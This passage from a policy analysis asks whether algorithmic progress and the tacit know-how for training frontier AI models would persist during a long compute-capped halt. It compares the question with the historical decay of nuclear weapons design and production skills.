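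That is probably too reassuring. Whitfill and colleagues assume, without testing it, that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Their test shows only that, within two families of models, the length of task a model can complete rises steadily with training compute. An agreement that permits inference might also let the number of chips keep growing, and companies could use some of them for experiments.

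### Barnett's 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to find methods that worked. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, he estimated the compute used for every model trained for the original paper and added up the results. He also estimated the speed of the hardware used, since some methods need little calculation but many chips.

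The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One chip like those in the earlier examples could repeat them in 28 hours. ZeRO, a method for splitting a model's memory needs among many chips, took almost no computation to develop but used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible compute, mostly because they gave the same mathematical result more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model.

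Barnett then found that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The draft treaty he later co-wrote sets much looser limits. All 36 innovations used less compute in total than the 10²⁴ FLOP it would allow for one monitored training run, and 24 used less than 10²² FLOP, the threshold below which it requires no monitoring.

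However, the compute used to develop new methods has been rising. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, it grew 2.53-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue, the median innovation of this kind in 2028 would use about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

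Barnett's table gives some reasons to doubt the "about half" figure. None of the eight innovations from 2024 fits under the GPT-2 cap, although one comes close. He also applies the two caps separately, and only about 14 of the 36 innovations fit under both. He had hardware figures for 23 innovations, and 12 of the 13 without them used more compute than GPT-2, so his estimate of the share that would fit on eight H100s is probably too high.

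The figures also leave out failed experiments and any later work to confirm that a method works in large models. Failed experiments may use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Even if including failures raised every total tenfold, 15 of the 36 innovations would still fit under the GPT-2 cap.

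However, the papers record the hardware researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. A company with thousands of chips has little reason to design an experiment that needs only eight. Under a cap, researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, or use fewer chips for longer.

Barnett's method gives every innovation equal weight, so a slightly better way of scaling a network's internal numbers counts as much as the transformer. It isn't clear that this exaggerates what small experiments contribute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains grow with scale. By their figures, the transformer accounts for about 72% of pretraining progress up to 2023, measured logarithmically, and the Chinchilla rule for about 16%. Researchers found the transformer with a fiftieth of the GPT-2 cap, while the Chinchilla study used about fifty times the cap. Weighting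 innovations by the size of their gains would therefore increase the share discoverable in small experiments, but almost entirely because of the transformer paper. That paper could not show that the transformer's advantage would keep growing in much larger models.

### Gains that need scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) classify algorithmic advances by whether their benefit depends on scale. Compute-independent advances help about as much at small scale as at large scale, while compute-dependent advances help a lot at large scale but help little, or even do harm, at small scale. They measure the benefit as compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs. A gain of 2 means that the new method reaches the same performance with half the compute.

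They tested five methods on nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and recorded the unmodified model's final loss. If a modified model reached that loss after 25,000 steps, its gain was 2. If it never reached that loss, they compared how long both models took to reach the modified model's best loss.

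| Method | Classification | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

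Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their classification, but the results are mixed. The combined gain of the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, these methods would contribute very little at the frontier. Neither "dependent" method gave a gain above 1 at either size, so the experiment shows only that they became less harmful as the model grew. One figure also looks wrong. At the larger size, the model with sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which by the definition above should mean a gain of more than 1.

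The larger gains come from published results. Sanderson and colleagues credit the transformer with a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture-of-experts designs with a 7- to 11-fold gain, and classify both as compute-dependent. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a newsletter about the project, Josephson (2025) guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, but he doesn't show how he arrived at this figure. The project's own estimates imply a share of between 80 and 90% on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

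DeepSeek-V3 is their main example of progress with limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for Llama 3.1-405B, which used better chips and performed no better. That suggests an 11-fold gain from better methods, though the two models differed in many ways, including their data. But DeepSeek was short of chips only by frontier standards. According to Barnett's figures, the experiments behind one of its main innovations, a more compact form of attention, used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 80 times the GPT-2 cap. The example suggests that export controls don't stop research, but it is weak evidence of what people could do with eight chips.

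Tom Davidson, whose objection to Plan A came up earlier, argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few experiments are near frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Both points seem right, so it matters whether an agreement's limit still allows experiments of that size. The draft treaty would allow them on monitored chips.

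The transformer also shows that researchers can discover an advance without much compute, even when most of its value depends on having more. In the original experiments, it matched the best earlier translation systems with about a twentieth of their compute, in a run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A laboratory under a compute cap could have seen that result, but not how the method would perform in a model a million times larger. A state leaving an agreement might still be willing to gamble on scaling it up.

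### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

If careful thought can replace experiments, a cap on compute slows research less. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily people and compute can replace each other from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so how far the companies shifted towards compute should show this. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, people and compute can largely replace each other, and near 0, more of one is useless without more of the other.

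Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58 when they count raw compute. But frontier models also grew, so an experiment close to frontier size needed more compute. When they count near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data can't show which is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much compute as training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies nine times as much. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote that later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

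Even if algorithmic research requires near-frontier experiments, a cap could make them easier to run. Suppose a company has 10²⁶ FLOP a year for research. When frontier models take 10²⁶ FLOP, it can run one full-size experiment a year. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, it can run a hundred at the largest permitted size. Research on permitted models might therefore go quite well, but researchers might have to guess what works for larger models because they couldn't test them.

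### Money and motives

Investors fund most of this research because they expect stronger models, since AI companies' revenue doesn't yet cover their spending, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Under a ten-year ban on stronger models, much of the money and talent would presumably leave, as the reply to the overhang argument predicts. The last row of the table at the start of this section, where effort drops to a tenth, would then be more realistic than assuming that effort stays constant.

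Companies would still have a good reason to make permitted models cheaper to run. Some of that work would do little for training. Multi-query attention, for example, made a model generate text about 12 times faster in the original tests but left its training speed almost unchanged. However, faster generation also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, so this work could still help with some training.

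Limits would probably change the direction of research as well as its amount. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is capped, better algorithms stop raising capability once A reaches T. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that today's methods may favour large models because researchers expected to have ever more compute. Under a long limit, researchers might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett expects a similar shift.

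A covert project with a few hundred chips most needs methods for small training runs. A state that openly left the agreement and rebuilt large data centres would benefit less from those methods, since its engineers would know little about how they behaved at that scale. Ten years of capped research could therefore make cheating easier but do less to shorten an open rebuild.

### When AI systems do the research

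Most proposals for a halt would let people keep running existing models, and those models can already do part of an AI researcher's job. The evidence on how much they can do comes mainly from the companies that build them. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

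None of these figures measures research progress. More code can simply mean longer code, and a share that grows 100-fold may still be small, as Cunningham and colleagues think is likely. Anthropic also found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company was more cautious in its August risk report, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

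Cunningham and colleagues ask when this help would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even with no growth in staff or chips. For this to happen, better algorithms must produce more capable models, and those models must speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues built from many tests. With their values for the other parts of the loop, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

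Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If research is less than twice as fast, the gain is at most about 4% a point. They also expect the effect of each point to increase, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

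A halt would weaken this loop further. Suppose the best existing model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the agreement caps new runs at 10²⁴. Until methods improve a hundredfold, every new model would be worse than the one already in use, so better algorithms would not produce better AI researchers. A hundredfold improvement would take about four years at the old rate of threefold a year, and more than ten if research effort stayed level. In the meantime, existing models would give research a one-time boost. If they doubled the effective effort, the ten-year fall in the table would be 23-fold instead of 12-fold, or 77-fold instead of 42-fold.

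Better software could still let each copy of the old model run on less compute, so researchers could use more copies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates this effect from growth in capability, which reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, tasks complement one another, so plentiful AI labour can't fully make up for slow human work on the tasks AI can't do. Freezing capability would leave the share of human-only tasks unchanged, unless people found better ways to use the old models.

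METR's tests suggest that adding more AI agents may not speed up algorithmic research much. METR had agents try to speed up nanoGPT's training, a problem on which people already compete. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding more at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. This result comes from a single agent run on one heavily optimised task. A neglected problem, such as training well under a new compute cap, might offer many more easy improvements.

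### Evidence from groups with little compute

The most useful evidence would come from groups that have already spent years working with little compute. Seven of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list came from academic researchers, and five of those seven would have satisfied both of his caps. They include FlashAttention and AdamW, a widely used optimizer. But these are the academic ideas that Meta and DeepSeek chose to use, after others had tested many of them in larger models. The list doesn't show how many equally promising ideas failed.

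A proper study would pick laboratories whose compute stayed roughly level for at least five years and collect every training method they published, including those nobody adopted. Researchers would then retrain models with each method at, say, 10¹⁹, 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP. At the prices used earlier, each run at the largest size would cost about $210,000, so they might test only some of the methods at that size. If the yearly gain stayed near threefold despite level compute, the model behind the first table would be badly wrong, and limits would weaken almost as fast as past rates imply.

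The study would also have to separate a laboratory's own discoveries from those it borrowed. University groups read papers from Google and DeepSeek and often start from models that richer companies have trained. Under a worldwide halt, nobody would run the large experiments that these groups now use to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

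## Whether nuclear weapons knowledge decays when design stops

Even if algorithms kept improving during a long halt, the people who had trained the largest models would retire or take other jobs, and some of their skill might be lost. No country has stopped frontier AI development for years and then restarted it, so the closest well-studied comparison is nuclear weapons. Several countries have learned to build them with varying amounts of help, and the United States has stopped parts of the work for decades.

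MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if design stops and no new designers learn from the old ones, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". They think a state could build them again, but would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it. Their view differs from the usual one among defence scholars, which is that nobody can uninvent the bomb. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

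### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send to strangers. Tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill described earlier, comes mainly from practice and from working with people who already have it. Most cyclists, for example, could not explain how they ride, and children learn by trying and falling off.

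Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* traces the idea of tacit knowledge to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who settled in Britain and feared that governments would try to plan science. Polanyi thought only people who had done research could manage it, because "we can know more than we can tell". Later scholars used the idea mostly without its politics. One of Dennis's examples is the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers about it, but when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked.

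Widely copied explicit knowledge should survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge disappears unless people practise and teach it. The surviving instructions are too incomplete for someone to recover the skill by copying them, so MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason to expect relearning to be easier than learning was the first time. It may also be hard to tell whether the old skill has returned. For example, archaeologists have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools, but nobody can fully check whether they use the original technique.

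Skills can also stop being tacit. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", as Dennis puts it. Laboratories now buy a machine and learn to operate it. During a halt, practitioners could therefore lose their skill, but suppliers who still had legal customers might build the same skill into equipment that anyone could buy.

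### What the first designers had to learn

The Los Alamos laboratory grew to a technical staff of about 3,000 in less than three years, even though the idea of the atomic bomb was essentially complete by April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber lectured to the first recruits. Some physicists had expected much less work. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller not to bother joining, because building a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium.

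Much of the extra work was engineering. The laboratory first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun, but plutonium from reactors turned out to contain an isotope that would start the chain reaction too early. The laboratory switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides at once. The staff then had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, fire many detonators almost simultaneously, and make crucibles for molten plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that technological skill was just as important as nuclear physics.

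This history shows that published physics was not enough. It is less clear that the missing knowledge was tacit, because some of it may have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, that physicists did not have. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the record points towards tacit knowledge, but they call this conclusion tentative because historians had not examined the question directly.

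### The interviews with designers

Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. They spoke to designers and to specialists in the computer programs, called codes, that simulate nuclear explosions.

A modern code had between 100,000 and a million lines, but the designers did not fully trust it. One said the codes explained at best 95% of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured explosion came within 25% of it. Instruments could not go inside the bomb, so several different models might fit the same test measurements.

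Designers filled the gap with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. One tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic". New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one interviewee's count, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Senior designers reviewed junior designers' calculations, so judgement belonged to the group as well as to individuals.

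Manufacturing also relied on people's skill. For one metal-bonding process, no instrument matched the human eye at spotting the slight haze that meant a surface was clean. Factories sent Livermore's designers 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system, asking whether a part with a nick or scratch was still good enough.

Many of these people had a motive to stress judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and judgement came from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi have a fairly good reply to this objection. They say that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their codes, denied the role of tacit knowledge.

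A bigger problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on light, compact weapons, which have so little margin that a small error can ruin the explosion. Larger, simpler bombs are much less sensitive to errors. A state rebuilding in a hurry would presumably accept a heavy, inefficient weapon, so it would probably need less know-how than the interviews suggest.

### How long later programmes took

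If documents were enough to build a bomb, countries that had them should have built one quickly. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, who treat them as approximate.

| Country | Programme began | First explosion or weapon | Years | Known help with design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
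| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Shredded but legible Soviet notes |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

The Soviet team set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, using a diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that Soviet scientists and engineers still had to do all the same calculations and experiments, although the information let them concentrate on fewer approaches than the Americans had tried.

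British veterans of Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. Plans from 1944 assumed fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research, but by early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, including over 1,000 on weapons. The explosive castings shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. The team also changed the design twice, so it never made the copy it had planned.

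Pakistan may be a clearer case. According to American officials, China gave it the full design of a bomb tested in 1966, yet the Pakistanis needed several years to master implosion. Dennis adds that, if news reports are right, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. In that case, a uranium shortage cannot explain all the delay. But the evidence is second-hand, and outsiders do not know when Pakistan first had a working weapon.

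From the mid-1970s, Iraq acquired furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant computer programs, and it gathered the open literature thoroughly. By 1991 its scientists had produced at least five designs but no final, practical one. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a lack of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed a likely source of plutonium.

Some of the evidence fits the argument badly. Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union, even though it had people with direct experience and the Soviet Union had only documents. Britain had less to spend on producing plutonium, and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. These are reasonable explanations, but they also mean that the number of years a programme took cannot measure the effect of tacit knowledge. Nearly every programme had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium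 while it designed the weapon, so MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how long design alone takes.

The first test of every overseas programme also seems to have succeeded, which is awkward for the argument from tacit knowledge. Livermore's first two bombs failed even though it could read all of Los Alamos's files, and Dennis takes this as a sign of missing tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately chosen an untried material, uranium hydride, so the failures may reflect the risk of a new design more than the difficulty of repeating an old one.

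The American figure may be the most useful for estimating reconstitution time. The first nuclear test came 27 months after Serber's lectures. If regaining a lost skill is about as hard as acquiring it was, a state with similar resources would need a few years, not decades. That would still be much longer than the nine months that rivals needed to notice and respond in the example at the start. MacKenzie and Spinardi expect that, in a world of open borders and good intelligence services, other states might detect such an effort before it succeeded.

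### What MacKenzie and Spinardi concede

MacKenzie and Spinardi think the knowledge would disappear only after a long gap, perhaps two generations, and they give three reasons why even then a state might not have to start from nothing.

People would still know that the bomb works. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments doubted that it was feasible enough to justify spending as much as the Americans did. Scientists in later programmes knew that it was feasible and that both a uranium gun weapon and a plutonium implosion weapon had worked, so they could choose one material and one design and ignore the rest.

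Related industries would preserve some of the skill. Engineers at civilian nuclear power plants handle radioactive metals and calculate how neutrons behave in them. Specialists in shaped explosives work in anti-tank weapons, mining and artificial diamond production. A ban on nuclear weapons would leave most of these people in their jobs.

A crude bomb might need much less skill than any government has used so far, though as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried to build one. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that a group with enough plutonium could build one around two steel kitchen mixing bowls, with plastic explosive shaped by hand. Teller dismissed the idea of a garage bomb as a myth. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, arguing that the builders would need people with practical experience in several fields.

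Hydrogen bombs may also depend less on tacit knowledge than atomic bombs do. The Soviet Union, Britain and China all took less time than the United States to get from their first atomic bomb to their first hydrogen bomb. The designers also felt more confident calculating the behavior of a weapon's second stage than of its first. The need for tacit knowledge may therefore slow the first step in rebuilding an arsenal much more than the later ones.

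### Lost skill and lost plant

A country that struggles to restart production may have lost the people who knew how to do the work, the buildings to do it in, or both. One can tell these apart by asking whether the original staff could start again at once if they all returned with their memories intact.

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made plutonium pits, the cores of the first stage of a nuclear weapon, until production stopped in 1989 amid safety and environmental problems. Ritchie (2023) reports in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that the closure left the United States little choice but to stop making its W-88 warhead, and that officials expected to need at least 12 years to relocate the lost capabilities. For decades afterwards, the country made pits only in small batches at Los Alamos. Skills certainly faded during that time, but the lack of a suitable building would have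 caused a long gap even if nobody had forgotten anything.

A restart can be much faster when the building is still there. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee, for example, stopped processing uranium parts for warheads in 1994 after violations of safety controls, and resumed in the late 1990s.

Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in the W76 warhead, is a better example of lost knowledge. The United States stopped making the material around the end of the Cold War. When it needed more in the 2000s to refurbish the warheads, most of the people who had made it were gone and few records remained. Engineers built a new facility and reconstructed the old process as well as they could, but the product was not right. They eventually found that modern methods removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The material depended on that impurity, and the original workers had not known that it mattered.

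Better training of successors might not have prevented this, because nobody had the crucial knowledge to pass on. The old process worked partly by luck, and it stopped working when a supplier or a cleaning method changed. Engineers solved the problem, and the United States remained a nuclear power throughout. Fogbank is therefore good evidence that a restart can take longer than expected, but much weaker evidence that a country can forget how to make a bomb.

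### Bomb designs from open sources

In the 1960s Livermore tested how much experience a bomb designer needs by asking a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. In this Nth Country Experiment, they chose implosion, the harder method, and by 1967 had a design that experts thought credible. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention similar efforts by undergraduates at Princeton and MIT, and by scientists waiting for security clearance at the weapons laboratories.

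These exercises are strong evidence that people without design experience can produce a plausible design. However, nobody built or tested the Livermore physicists' bomb, so the physicists never had to cast plutonium or deal with cracked explosives. They also had help that a secret programme would lack, because they could describe an experiment on paper and the laboratory's experts would tell them the likely result.

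The Soviet, British and Chinese programmes had most of their trouble at that later stage, and Iraq also had designs it could not turn into a weapon. Both findings can therefore be true. A competent team can probably recover the design of a simple bomb from a library in two or three years, but building the bomb takes further work that reading cannot replace.

### Keeping skill alive without tests

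The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. Since then it has relied on stockpile stewardship, which combines computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and regular inspection of old warheads. If this work preserves designers' judgement, their knowledge need not decay much during a halt.

An earlier pause in testing gives some reason for doubt. During a voluntary moratorium that began in 1958 and lasted three years, some senior designers left and those who remained came to trust their computer codes more. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that after testing resumed, one test showed that designers had severely underestimated how the decay of tritium, a form of hydrogen in the warheads, would affect performance, which cast doubt on many weapons in the arsenal. The designers had grown more confident while they had no tests to check their predictions, so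 a survey of their confidence would have missed the problem.

Codes and computers have improved greatly since 1961, though modern warheads also tolerate less error. Gusterson (2005) describes scientists training a new generation to maintain weapons it could not test. Even replacing an old glue could make a design team nervous. The scientists were also retrieving test data from the 1950s and 1960s from filing cabinets and interpreting it with modern physics. Some of that work may have made tacit knowledge explicit, so stewardship could leave better documentation than testing did.

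Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos treats tacit knowledge as partly a matter of trust between groups. On this view, a written procedure may be enough for engineers who trust its authors, while outsiders insist that the same document leaves out something essential. This would help explain a worry raised in 1993, when 22 current and former Los Alamos leaders discussed the laboratory's future. One of them feared that after a test ban there would be "no shortage of people" willing to certify untested weapons, a concern about whose word to accept as much as about what anyone knew.

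But trust cannot be the whole explanation, because a bomb works or fizzles regardless of whether its designers trust one another. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that people seldom disagreed over whether a nuclear test had succeeded, even when they argued about why one had failed. Trust matters more when tests stop, because there is no longer an outside check on who is right.

### Taking apart a whole system

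Ritchie describes a nuclear weapons programme as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. The system lasts only while people keep paying for it, staffing it and believing in it. Disarmament gets harder to reverse as the links between these parts break and then as the parts disappear. Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which production stops but the people and equipment remain, and strong decline, in which too few of the parts survive to be reconnected.

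The United States moved towards strong decline in the 1990s without intending to disarm. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, and officers saw less reason to build a career around them. The laboratories struggled to attract and keep staff, and factories closed. The government then spent heavily to stop the decline. Ritchie cites Sims and Christopher Henke, who call stewardship a form of repair, because it restored institutions and a sense of purpose as well as equipment.

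Nuclear testing is Ritchie's best evidence that capabilities decay even when a government tries to preserve them. From 1993, a presidential directive required the United States to be able to conduct an underground test within two to three years of deciding to do so. Staff ran exercises at the Nevada test site and kept a list of retired experts to call on. Yet a 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the old teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired Los Alamos official, John Hopkins, wrote that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Another analyst counted 15 specialities that a test would require.

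This decline is less reassuring because the two to three years applied to a test with full instruments. In 2017 the Department of Energy thought it could carry out a simple test in 6 to 10 months if it waived some procedures, while a test for a new capability would take five years. A state racing to rebuild might only want to know whether its bomb explodes, and could skip most of the measurements that make American tests slow.

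Ritchie acknowledges that his account is speculative, since no long-established nuclear power has disarmed. He also accepts that a state willing to commit whatever resources and time it took could probably rebuild. He advises working on motives as well as means. After 1991, for example, the United States helped former Soviet weapons scientists find civilian work so that they would not take their skills to other countries. Such programmes may reduce the danger from people with rare skills much sooner than waiting for them to retire.

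### Conditions that allowed the decay

Nuclear know-how faded under fairly unusual conditions. Each suggests something to check before applying the lesson to AI:

- **Few experts.** About fifty people did the most demanding American design work, and each took up to ten years to train. The equivalent figures for AI are the number of people who have led a frontier training run, how long they took to learn, and how many organisations employ them.
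- **Secrecy.** Classification kept practical detail inside a few laboratories, so outsiders could not keep the skill alive. For AI, it matters how much of that detail is in published papers and code, and how often experts move between companies.
- **No testing.** Without full tests, designers could not discover their own mistakes or train successors on real results. An AI agreement might still permit training runs large enough to expose the same kinds of mistake.
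- **Special materials and plant.** Plutonium, Fogbank and the factories that handled them had few other uses, so they disappeared when weapons production stopped. The question for AI is which chips, networks and buildings would stay in use for permitted work.
- **Limited overlap with legal work.** Nuclear power and conventional explosives preserved some of the skills, but not all. One could list the tasks in a frontier training run and mark those that engineers would still perform under the limits.

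## Whether the know-how of large training runs fades

Nobody has measured how fast the know-how for training large models would fade during a halt. The available evidence is indirect and covers how much of that know-how people have written down, how long newcomers have taken to learn it, and how much of it AI systems can now supply.

### Five skills in a large training run

Engineers have to keep thousands of chips working on one job, and chips often fail. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 chips, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Meta published the engineers' logbook in 2022. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.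 Engineers need software that finds the broken machine, replaces it and resumes the run from a saved copy of the weights.

They also have to notice when training goes wrong. Sometimes the model's error suddenly jumps and doesn't come back down. Meta's engineers dealt with this by going back to an earlier copy of the model and making smaller adjustments to the weights from then on. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes nearly everything about its OLMo models, traced some of these jumps to documents with long repeated sequences. Other faults are harder to spot. The *Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, describes restarting the training of a small model after a trillion tokens because a bug had given chips identical random numbers instead of different ones.

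The third skill is using small experiments to choose settings that will still work in a large model. The fourth is deciding how much code, mathematics and ordinary text to train on, and in what order. The fifth is building reinforcement-learning environments whose graders the model can't easily exploit.

These last three skills seem to depend most on intuition. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, researchers look through the data, form hunches and launch "yolo runs", large experiments that they haven't justified step by step. Post-training involves many small rounds of training, sometimes merging several versions of a model, and is easy to get wrong. The newsletter's author helped build Tülu 3, an open set of post-trained models. The team found that a small dataset meant to teach instruction-following also improved the model's mathematics, which the author calls a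 lucky find.

### Evidence that the skill is tacit and scarce

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, divide the details missing from machine-learning papers into three kinds. The first are details that authors omit because they assume readers know earlier work, and readers can recover these from the code of related papers. The second come from experience, and readers can recover them by running the program and watching what happens. The third are habits shared by a whole field, which become visible only when someone compares many programs.

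Li and colleagues built an agent system that uses all three sources. On 40 recent papers, the programs it wrote performed within about 10% of the authors' own code on average. But Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as whatever these sources can reveal, so the result doesn't show how much skill the sources miss. During a halt, the related code would survive on disk. Engineers could still learn by running small models, but not by running very large ones.

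High pay for AI researchers is evidence that their know-how is scarce, but it isn't conclusive. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years. Someone who made $10 billion worth of chips 3% more productive would add $300 million in value, so even a small advantage over other researchers could justify that offer. Companies may also be paying for new ideas, which a state repeating an old training run would need much less.

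Meta's record suggests that money and documents are not enough to produce a good model. By May 2025, 11 of the 14 people credited on its first Llama paper had left, according to Business Insider. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many users, although Meta still had its code, its records and a very large stock of chips. The departures may have contributed, but Llama 4 was also the first Llama to use a mixture-of-experts design, so the trouble may have come from trying something new, as with Livermore's first bombs.

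The 61-fold spread in efficiency between developers is weaker evidence for the importance of know-how than it looks. Mertens and colleagues list better datasets and stronger teacher models among its possible causes, and a state could store both. Depending on the sample, differences between developers explain 14 to 34% of the variation in test scores, while factors specific to each model explain 32 to 47%. If the spread came mainly from skills that each company could apply reliably, models from the same company would probably be more alike. Some of the variation within companies is probably deliberate specialisation, and some may be luck, which even an experienced team could not repeat at will.

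### Evidence that it is becoming explicit

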